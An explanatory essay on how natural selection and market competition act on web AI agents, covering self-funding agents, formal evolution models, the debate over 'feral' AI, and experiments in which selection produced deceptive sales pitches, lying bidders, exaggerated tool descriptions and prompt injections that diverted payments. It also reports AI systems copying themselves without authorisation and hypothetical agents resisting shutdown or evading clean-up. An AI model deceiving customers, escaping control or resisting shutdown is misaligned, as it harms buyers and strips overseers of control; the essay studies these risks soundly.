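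Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code, may show how agents diverge. After separate experience on X, Adam said he wanted no human involvement in his children's design, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong describe this as emergent self-determination. A simpler explanation is that language models give different answers when their memories contain different conversations, and with only one pair of agents, the difference could also be due to chance. Memory was also easy to corrupt, as trolls showed by repeating an insult until an agent started using it.

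### Sigil Wen's automatons

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen presented a more ambitious project, Conway. A Conway "automaton" is an agent with a wallet and the goal of earning enough to cover its running costs. It can rent servers, buy web domains, pay for its model and edit its own code without asking anyone. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were already running and looking for revenue in prediction markets and online software.

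These are Wen's claims and have not been audited. He based the number of agents on how often they checked the code-sharing site GitHub for updates, which shows that programs were running but not that they were earning money. He was deliberately vague about which strategies were profitable, on the grounds that traders keep successful strategies secret. That is sensible for a trader, but it means outsiders can't check whether the strategies made money.

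The figures Wen did give suggest that the automatons, as a group, depended on his money. He said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He expects most of them to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups, so some may still have covered their own costs. To show that one had, he would need to publish its income and full costs over several months, with his own contributions listed separately.

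### Why a lone agent may struggle

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. The original Spore.fun agent comes closest to self-funding, since it was still running after almost five months with a large balance. Not all the money from speculators should count as a subsidy, but the developers protected the experiment with unpaid work, and a lucky coin launch doesn't provide a steady income.

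Qu and colleagues expect economics to delay such agents but not prevent them. They argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work or for some of the time, and that computing keeps getting cheaper.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, puts the chance of a flood of self-funding agents in the next few years at about 35%. A commenter on the essay raises a good objection. If an agent can do profitable work, a company can run the same model on cheaper computing and electricity, and it already has customers. Suppose the company does the $40 programming job with $20 of computing and lowers the price to $28. The lone agent, which still pays $30, now loses $2 on every job even if it never fails. Cheaper computing doesn't solve this, because it lowers the company's costs too.

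The objection is strongest for ordinary work that many companies want to do, and weaker for jobs too small or disreputable for them. Even there, the commenter thinks that criminal gangs and intelligence agencies would have similar advantages. Self-funding agents may therefore become possible but remain rare.

### When the owner dies

An agent with savings can outlast its owner without earning anything. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, explore this through design fiction, which uses invented documents to think about possible futures. Their fictional document is a technical standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They don't document a real agent whose owner has died.

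It is technically plausible for an agent to pay for its own existence. If it holds its own keys and pays its bills from a blockchain wallet, it doesn't stop when its owner dies, loses the password or forgets about it, because a blockchain has no way to detect whether a wallet's owner is alive. The agent freezes when the money runs out, but anyone can revive it years later by adding funds to the wallet. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like farm animals that have gone wild. Who would be liable for the damage they do is a hard legal question.

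At a dollar an hour, the $114,072 in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would pay for 13 years of continuous running, even if the agent earned nothing in that time. An agent could therefore run without an owner well before one could earn enough to cover its own costs.

But thirteen years is a long time for everything else the agent depends on to keep working. Its provider could retire the model, and its host could shut down. As Hu and Rong point out, X requires accounts that use its programming interface to keep a verified phone number on record, so an agent like this one could lose its audience when its late owner's phone contract runs out.

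## When does natural selection act on agents, and on what?

Natural selection acts on web agents when some versions spread faster than others because of traits that their copies keep. An agent doesn't have to support itself or have offspring for this to happen. Suppose a travel company runs two versions of a booking agent, one that asks hotels for a discount and one that doesn't. The version that asks gets cheaper rooms, so the company gives it more of the work. A few months later, the company's agents ask for discounts more often on average, although nobody has retrained them.

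The two versions are *variants*, which can differ in model, instructions, tools or strategy. A variant's *fitness* is the rate at which people or programs copy it or keep it in use, relative to other variants. The company's interest in cheap rooms is a *selection pressure*, a feature of the environment that makes some variants spread faster than others.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI:

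1. Individuals differ in their traits (variation).
2. Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention).
3. Variants spread at different rates (differential fitness).

Web agents vary. Even the agents in Anthropic's office market, which were all copies of Claude, had different instructions from different owners. But a large number of agents doesn't guarantee much variety, as the near-identical listings in Coinbase's directory show.

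Inheritance is easy for software, since copying an agent's files passes on its instructions, tools and stored memories exactly. Hendrycks points out that traits can also pass on without copying, when a developer imitates an old agent in building a new one. However, an agent can change its behaviour without storing the change anywhere. A copy of Claudius, the office shopkeeper, probably wouldn't have inherited its short-lived decision to stop offering discount codes, but it would have inherited the price checks that Anthropic later added.

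It is hard to tell why one variant spreads faster than another, even when the difference is easy to see. A variant may have ten times as many copies as another because its owner happens to be rich, not because of its traits. Luck can also cause such differences, and biologists call it drift when it changes the make-up of a population. On Spore.fun, hype mattered more than the agents' design.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want auditors to check for such conditions before a system goes into use. Their list includes variation, inheritance, selection pressure, the ability to create new instances without a person, and access to the outside world, for example through browsers or cloud services. The travel company's agents would not meet the condition about creating new instances, but selection still acts on them because the company copies them. The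 list is therefore better at identifying agents that could evolve without people than at identifying selection in general.

### Models, instructions, tools, agents and firms

Selection can act at several levels of the agent economy at once, and something different spreads at each level.

| What spreads | How it gains ground | How it loses ground |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More operators build agents on it, and other developers imitate it | Operators switch to another, or the provider retires it |
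| Instructions | Operators copy a template that works | Operators rewrite or drop it |
| Tools and skills | More agents install them | Agents stop using them |
| Deployed agent | Its operator, or the agent itself, starts more copies | The operator shuts it down, or its money runs out |
| Operating firm | It wins customers, and rivals imitate it | It loses customers or goes bankrupt |

Many agents exist for only one job. The agent that bought Rowan's folding bike had no further work once the market closed, but that is not evidence about its fitness. The model it ran on and the way Anthropic had written its instructions could both still spread. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes with approval a similar point from Eric Drexler, one of the inventors of agoric computing. Drexler argues that AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, and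 that a modern system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. Such a system has no lasting individual that selection could equip with a survival instinct. The argument is weaker for an agent that keeps one wallet and one memory for months, as the original Spore.fun agent did.

Traits can also spread because they come packaged with something useful, which biologists call hitchhiking. Rowan's agent mentioned its owner's $100 ceiling at the start of the negotiation. If the model generally did this, every company that chose it for its low price would get the habit too.

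A tool can spread among agents even though it harms the firms that own them. For example, a price-comparison tool might quietly favour sellers who pay its maker a commission. Agents would install it because it is free, and their owners would overpay. Competition between firms might eventually remove the tool, since firms that use it have higher costs, but firms go bankrupt much more slowly than agents install software.

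### How fast a variant spreads

The *replicator rule* gives a variant's share of the population after each round of selection:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{fitness of the variant}}{\text{mean fitness of the population}}$$

Suppose that 1% of shopping agents use a new bargaining strategy and that their number grows 5% faster per day than the number of other agents. If the other agents have a fitness of 1, those using the strategy have a fitness of 1.05, and the mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005. After one day, the strategy's share is 1% × 1.05 ÷ 1.0005, or about 1.05%. Its share is about 4% after a month, 50% after 94 days and 99% after 188 days.

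A quicker way to get the same result is to use the ratio of the variant to everything else, which starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each day. To reach 1 to 1 it has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94 days. A variant that starts with one agent in 10,000 needs only twice as long, about 189 days. A smaller advantage causes a longer delay. With an edge of 1% a day, the variant would take 462 days to get from 1% to half.

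An advantage rarely stays constant for that long. A bargaining trick may stop working once most sellers have seen it, and a newer model may outperform the one the variant runs on.

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that millions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. With hourly instead of daily rounds, the bargaining strategy would reach half the population in four days. But fast copying produces fast selection only if owners can quickly find out which variant does better. If customers take two weeks to ask for refunds, an owner who compares profits after an hour will learn very little.

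### Separating selection from change during copying

The replicator rule assumes exact copies. The *Price equation*, which George Price developed for biology, doesn't. It describes how the average value of any trait *z* changes from one generation to the next, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

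The covariance is the effect of selection. It is positive if variants with more of the trait also have higher fitness *f* relative to the mean. The sum is the effect of changes during copying. It adds up, for each variant *n*, the difference between the copies' average trait *z′* and the original's trait *z*, weighted by the variant's share after selection.

In a hypothetical market, half the selling agents give a 10% discount on request and half give 20%, so the average is 15%. Owners compare profits, and within a month the number of agents giving 10% has risen by a fifth and the number giving 20% has fallen by a fifth. The split is now 60 to 40, so selection has lowered the average discount to 14%. But the owners have also moved all their agents to a newer model that adds three percentage points to every discount, so the average ends up at 17%.

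The market punishes generosity, but somebody who saw only the rise from 15% to 17% would conclude the opposite. The same mistake is possible with dishonesty. If agents lie more this year than last, the cause may be competition or an unrelated change in the models.

If the trait is fitness and all copies are exact, the sum is zero and the covariance becomes the variance in fitness divided by its mean. A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. But fitness is only the rate of copying, so agents with high fitness may still treat their customers badly.

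### How agents differ from organisms

A copied agent inherits what the original has stored in its memory or written into its code, unlike a blacksmith's children, who don't inherit the muscles he built up at work. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that an AI could also improve on purpose, whereas organisms depend on useful mutations arising by chance.

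Traits can also pass between unrelated agents. Bacteria exchange genes with bacteria other than their parents or offspring, and an article on Stuff compares this to an AI that works out which function it lacks, then finds the code and adds it. If agents from rival firms install skills from the same public library, a useful trick could reach all of them without any firm copying another's agent.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much inherited learning and deliberate search speed up adaptation. In their model, the environment changes suddenly. A small part of the population already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, and the rest still behave in the way that suited the old ones. A web example would be a large marketplace that redesigns its checkout page, which only a few agents can already use. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the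 population can catch up:

- In Darwinian evolution, no agent changes its behaviour, and the few that can use the new page gradually outgrow the rest. The rarer they are at the start, the longer this takes, without any upper limit. If no agent can use the page, the population never adapts.
- In Lamarckian evolution, which takes its name from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so adaptation works even if no agent could use the page at first.
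- In agent-directed evolution, an agent also tries out several modified versions of itself in each generation. An evaluator picks the best one, and that version then learns as before.

If learning closes 20% of the gap per generation, about a tenth of the gap is left after ten generations. If agents also try four modified versions per generation, they typically get that far in one generation when the problem is so easy that a single lucky attempt can close almost the whole gap. On harder problems, the benefit of trying more versions levels off.

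These speeds depend on the generous assumptions that every attempted change goes in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best attempt. When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator the wrong target, the agents approach the wrong behaviour, and trying more versions gets them there sooner while their measured scores keep improving. Natural selection can eventually correct this, because it responds to actual growth and not to the evaluator's scores, but the correction may be slow. It also helps people only if the fastest-growing behaviour is the one they wanted.

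Harris studies AIs that design their own successors. In his model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors, but people don't control which successors it designs. Average fitness can therefore fall, because a program can design a worse successor, which can then design an even worse one.

A program's long-run success depends on the growth of its whole line of descendants, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent", a geometric average of growth per generation. Suppose program A doubles its numbers at once but its descendants only hold steady, while program B holds steady at first and its descendants grow by half in each generation. B's line is larger by the third generation, but an operator who kept only the current month's best performers would have discarded B.

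Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only produces exact copies of itself. An archived version of a working agent is similar to a locked copy. But a program's fitness never changes in the model, whereas an archived shopping agent becomes less competitive as others improve. Harris also acknowledges that the model leaves out how AIs communicate and adjust to each other's behavior, a large omission where agents trade with each other.

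The model's result on deception matters most for web agents. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. People control the allocation of computing throughout the model, but that control doesn't protect them if they can be fooled about what they are copying. Harris suggests basing the allocation on performance in a well-defined computational task instead of on human judgement.

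### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks reached a broader conclusion three years earlier, without a formal model. By "selfish" behaviour, he means behaviour that helps an AI spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. His argument has four steps:

1. There will be many different AI agents, developers will build new ones from old ones, and some will spread faster than others. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold.
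2. Competition pushes companies and armed forces to leave more decisions to AI and to drop their checks on it. Selection then increasingly determines which agents exist, whatever their designers intended.
3. Selection favours selfish agents over considerate ones.
4. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, and once they are more capable than people, people may be unable to regain control.

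The first step is hard to dispute. For the second, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning replaced such programs because it performed better, although nobody fully understands how its models reach their decisions. This is good evidence that developers give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they would accept a disobedient product, since disobedience is a defect that customers notice.

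Hendrycks supports the third step with a hypothetical in which one company tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" and a competitor tells its AI "don't break the law". The two AIs behave identically most of the time, but the first can also break the law when that would be profitable. This gives it an advantage only if the profit exceeds what the company can expect to lose in fines and customers, so the step depends on how well law enforcement and customers detect cheating.

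Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also makes the third step easier to defend than it should be. He says that an AI that takes over a task and puts a person out of a job is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, an agent that spreads because it does good work cheaply can count as selfish, but a world full of such agents would be less alarming than the conclusion suggests.

One of Hendrycks's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. He describes web browsers as an evolving population in which Internet Explorer died out because users found it slow and insecure, even though Microsoft tried to force it on people. Users did the selecting, and the browsers that replaced it were better for them.

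### Domesticated or feral?

Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) base their objection in *The Selfish Machine* on this kind of selection. They accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that this makes selfishness likely. In their view, which draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent beings with foresight. Dog breeders, for example, selected against attacks on people, and most dogs are gentle as a result. Developers and customers likewise select AI for obedience and helpfulness, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines.

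Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as human control over an animal's reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since many roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger to human societies if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

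In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, makes a similar distinction. In a *breeder scenario*, people decide which variants to copy and by what standard. In an *ecosystem scenario*, variants spread or vanish according to their own success in an open environment, without a person choosing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and which has produced parasites and parasites of those parasites, though only inside a sealed computer system.

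Boudry replied in PNAS with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and at greater length in an online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close AI is to it and whether it is safe for people to breed AI in the meantime.

### Is breeding safe?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control, so greater ability doesn't by itself create a wish to escape.

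The chess example applies only partly to web agents. A chess program needs no skill that would help it survive without an owner, but developers improve web agents at opening accounts, writing code and paying bills, all of which an independent agent would need to do. Boudry may still be right that a capable agent has no wish to escape. Even without that wish, an agent with these skills could outlast its owner because of a careless instruction to keep the business running.

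The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many people with different aims still counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They think this resembles an ecosystem more than a farm, because users, hobbyists and competitors then select for different things. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will turn out the same way. If criminals select agents for fraud, the harm still comes from what people want, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

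Boudry's point about responsibility is persuasive, but it depends on breeders knowing what they are choosing. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this but replies that, until recently, breeders always chose animals by their outward traits, without understanding the underlying biology.

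Overlooking a rare fault can affect far more cases in software than in dog breeding, where it affects a few litters. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one of every 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If copies of the agent then carry out a million tasks a day, they will cause around 100 disasters a day.

Boudry also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is plausible for a chatbot that answers a single question. The argument fails when an owner runs ten variants of a sales agent, keeps the one that earns the most and never reads the conversations. Such an owner is still a breeder in Boudry's sense, but if the winning variant earned more by lying, the owner has selected for deception without meaning to.

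### Who controls copying, and for how long?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, takes an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result on programming tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem, because the search is open-ended and improves the agents' ability to modify code. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which agents have offspring. He is right that people set the standard, but they don't have to approve each offspring.

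Most of the agents described so far also have breeders. Spore.fun's developers could switch off any agent, and Sigil Wen's automatons relied on his credit cards. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that they make a move to an ecosystem possible. A copy still needs computing power that somebody pays for or doesn't notice being used, so the ability to copy isn't enough to create a lasting population.

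If such a population did arise, trying to remove it could leave survivors that are harder to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million unwanted agents are running, one in a thousand can hide, and each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary agents and 90% of the hidden ones. If none copy themselves in between, after three clean-ups hidden agents make up half the survivors, but only about two agents are left. The hidden agents last only if they multiply at least tenfold between clean-ups. Imperfect control does select for evasion, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn, but it can still wipe out a population that copies itself slowly.

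Boudry expects feral agents to appear eventually, by accident or through malice. He thinks this would lead to a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down the feral agents. A commenter on his essay adds that agents descended from tame ones would start out fairly tame, just as feral dogs still wag their tails.

How long escaped agents would stay tame is the least settled part of the dispute. Boudry thinks that unless somebody programmed a drive for self-preservation, it would take thousands of generations of blind selection to arise. That may be true of a drive that has to develop from nothing. But if 1% of the escaped agents already resisted shutdown, and this gave them a 5% advantage per generation, they would be the majority after 95 generations. Deliberate redesign could shorten the process further, though biological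 precedents are little help in estimating by how much.

Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should act now. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle does not account for the benefits people give up, and cites the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

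## What behaviour does competition on the web reward?

Competition rewards agents for scoring well on whatever the market measures, usually sales, clicks, ratings, speed or price. The principal often wants something harder to measure. Suppose a company's employees want quiet hotel rooms near their meetings. The company books through several variants of an agent and gives the most work to the one with the lowest average price per night. One variant finds cheaper rooms by booking beside the motorway on the edge of town. The company copies this variant because it sees the room price on the day of booking, while the effects of bad nights and the taxi fares show up weeks later, with the fares charged to another department's budget.

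The company chooses which variant to copy by price, so selection acts on price. Distance from the meetings also increases because it accompanies the low price, an effect called hitchhiking. Under Goodhart's law, a related rule, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of teachers who prepare pupils for the test at the expense of understanding.

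### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) bred agents under conditions that made this side effect easy to see. In each round, 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong.

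An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" and gave the result to a new agent. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them or how well they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. Another did not fine them for wrong answers but charged one unit for every token they wrote. A third, neutral population had no money, and each round the researchers replaced two random agents with altered copies of other random agents. This served as a control because Claude might improve or spoil prompts by rewriting them, even without selection. The researchers ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

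| Population | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fined for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents gained by being brief, and Claude usually gets such problems wrong if it doesn't write out the steps. Agents gained nothing from the wrong answers themselves. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

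The agents' lifetimes overlapped, so there were no distinct generations. The token market replaced about 50 agents per run, two and a half times its population, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder. The market with fines replaced fewer than 20 agents per run. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the market with fines, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. By the last round, the average agent in the market with fines was profitable, but the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round, so agents there were still under pressure to write less.

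Accuracy also rose in the neutral population. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but Claude may tend to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. Selection may therefore explain only part of the improvement in the market with fines. The collapse in the token market went against this tendency, so selection is its only plausible cause.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues doesn't show whether competition would have favoured honesty. It measured only accuracy and token use, and the agents had nobody to deceive because they didn't communicate, bargain or set prices. It also used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers had tuned some of the settings in a pilot. The experiment shows that a market can select for a trait without putting a price on it, but not how often real markets do so. The token charge is realistic, since most operators pay for the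 text their agents produce. Pilgrim and colleagues expect customers to notice bad work when they check it, but many customers don't check.

### Models trained on their audience's choices

Most sellers on the web have to persuade somebody, which gives them a chance to deceive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

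The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained and a trained model of equal persuasiveness would each win 50% of their contests.

| Task and type of deception | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with deception, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresented products | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresented products | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
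| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception rose after training in five of the six comparisons. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. The relative increases were large, but the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, yet it appeared in fewer than one in 20 posts even after training.

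The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models trained by different methods. The model whose sales rose by 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before, while the model with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points in sales.

Winning and deceiving are also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often, in about 15 of 1,024 pitches instead of nine, but gained almost no customers from this. Llama spread less disinformation on social media as it became more popular. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation didn't increase on average.

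The gains in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But these people only read the descriptions. Customers who bought the watch case would know what it was made of, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish such inventions.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more alarming claim on weaker evidence, concluding that competition pushes agents towards deception. Their agents, which ran on larger models, bid for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions once in light of the result. When GPT-5 was given no guidance on honesty, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. But before the rewrite, GPT-5 already told at least one lie in 94% of sessions and lost nearly all of them,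 so extra lies can hardly explain most of its success.

Agents guided towards honesty could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this guidance. However, roughly 40% of turns in that group still contained falsehoods, so the experiment is a poor test of whether honest bidders can compete. GPT-4o played the client in every contest and also judged which statements were deceptive, so the results depend heavily on one model's judgements.

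### The first acceptable offer

If the customer is an agent too, sellers have to adapt to its habits. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study these habits. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. If the business met every requirement, such as having the right dishes and live music, the customer's benefit was the value of the order minus the price. Otherwise, the customer lost the money.

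When the buying agents received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit. But increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they had found.

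Buying agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose contractors' first offers 60% of the time and their third offers 13.3%.

In such a market, a restaurant gains more customers from faster replies than from better food or lower prices. The most successful agent might be one that sends an offer before checking whether the kitchen still has the dish. The simulation couldn't test this prediction because its sellers couldn't learn from their results. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying faster by collecting offers for a minute and showing them to the buyer together.

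Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as commands to the buying agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models were not, and the disguised commands often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. A seller spends nothing to invent an award, so it can profit even if most buyers ignore the claim, as long as careful buyers don't shun the seller.

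It is not clear that newer buying agents have stopped favouring whatever comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers are strongly biased towards the first option. According to *PriceBench* (2026), a model has to pass a check for the first-offer effect before its real preferences can be measured. Another 2026 experiment, which let sellers adapt, measured how often two current buying agents pick the first item in a list, which is not quite the same as picking the first offer to arrive.

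### Competing for agents' attention

Websites have long competed for people's attention. As agents take over shopping, sellers compete for agents' attention instead, which some researchers call the agent attention economy. They compete largely through text, since a buying agent usually reads a description before it chooses. Publishers already write pages that AI search engines are likely to pick up, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

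In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether selling agents would do this without being told to. They took ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon and ten for Instagram. Before opening the market, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and checked the results for 12 facts about each, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 possible questions on each platform.

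Every tool then had a selling agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds, using up to 300 characters. The agent saw a real example of its own tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. It was told to get its tool selected more often, and its instructions mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration. The buyers, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5 and Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

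Sellers built on all five models tested began to promise more facts, including some that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild. At the end, their descriptions contained on average at most 0.8 claims that the example output contradicted. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. (Tang and colleagues mostly work at Google, which makes that model, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.)

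The Gemini sellers also copied the wording of the best-selling tools until the descriptions were hard to tell apart. The buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. A database of sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any questions, won customers only when its seller falsely described it as a tool for collecting product data.

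The false claims in this experiment spread because agents imitated each other's text. No seller went bankrupt or had offspring. A useful skill could spread through a public library in much the same way.

Mild exaggeration didn't harm the buyers. In 11 of the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, their success rate ended higher than it began, because descriptions that listed more facts also made the working tools easier to compare. But the seller with the best tool often lost sales. The most capable Amazon tool's share of sales fell from about 63% to 49% when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the sellers, and to 21% when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. Its share rose only with Claude Opus 5, to 70%. The lost customers went to other tools that worked, so a market can keep serving its buyers while giving sellers less reason to offer the best product.

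The collapse under Gemini resembles George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so sellers can't charge more for good cars. But the experiment made such a collapse more likely by leaving out reviews, refunds and repeat business. Buyers had no memory of earlier purchases, so a tool's past failures didn't deter them. Buyers in real markets have more ways to punish a bad seller, though public ratings of agents are a weak defence when most rated agents have only one rater.

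### Selection for pleasing people

Customers also abandon agents that cheat them, make mistakes or ignore instructions, so Boudry expects market selection to produce obedient AI. Heylighen argues that a language model lacks any drive to preserve itself or dominate anyone, because it produces output for others and takes its goals from their requests. An organism, by contrast, has to keep itself alive, and natural selection has given it drives that help it do so.

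This is a good reason to doubt that today's agents secretly want power, but harmful behaviour can spread without that desire. The silent calculators had no motive for being useless. Heylighen's contrast is also less sharp for a self-funding agent whose goal is to cover its own costs, because it has something to maintain, even if a person gave it that goal.

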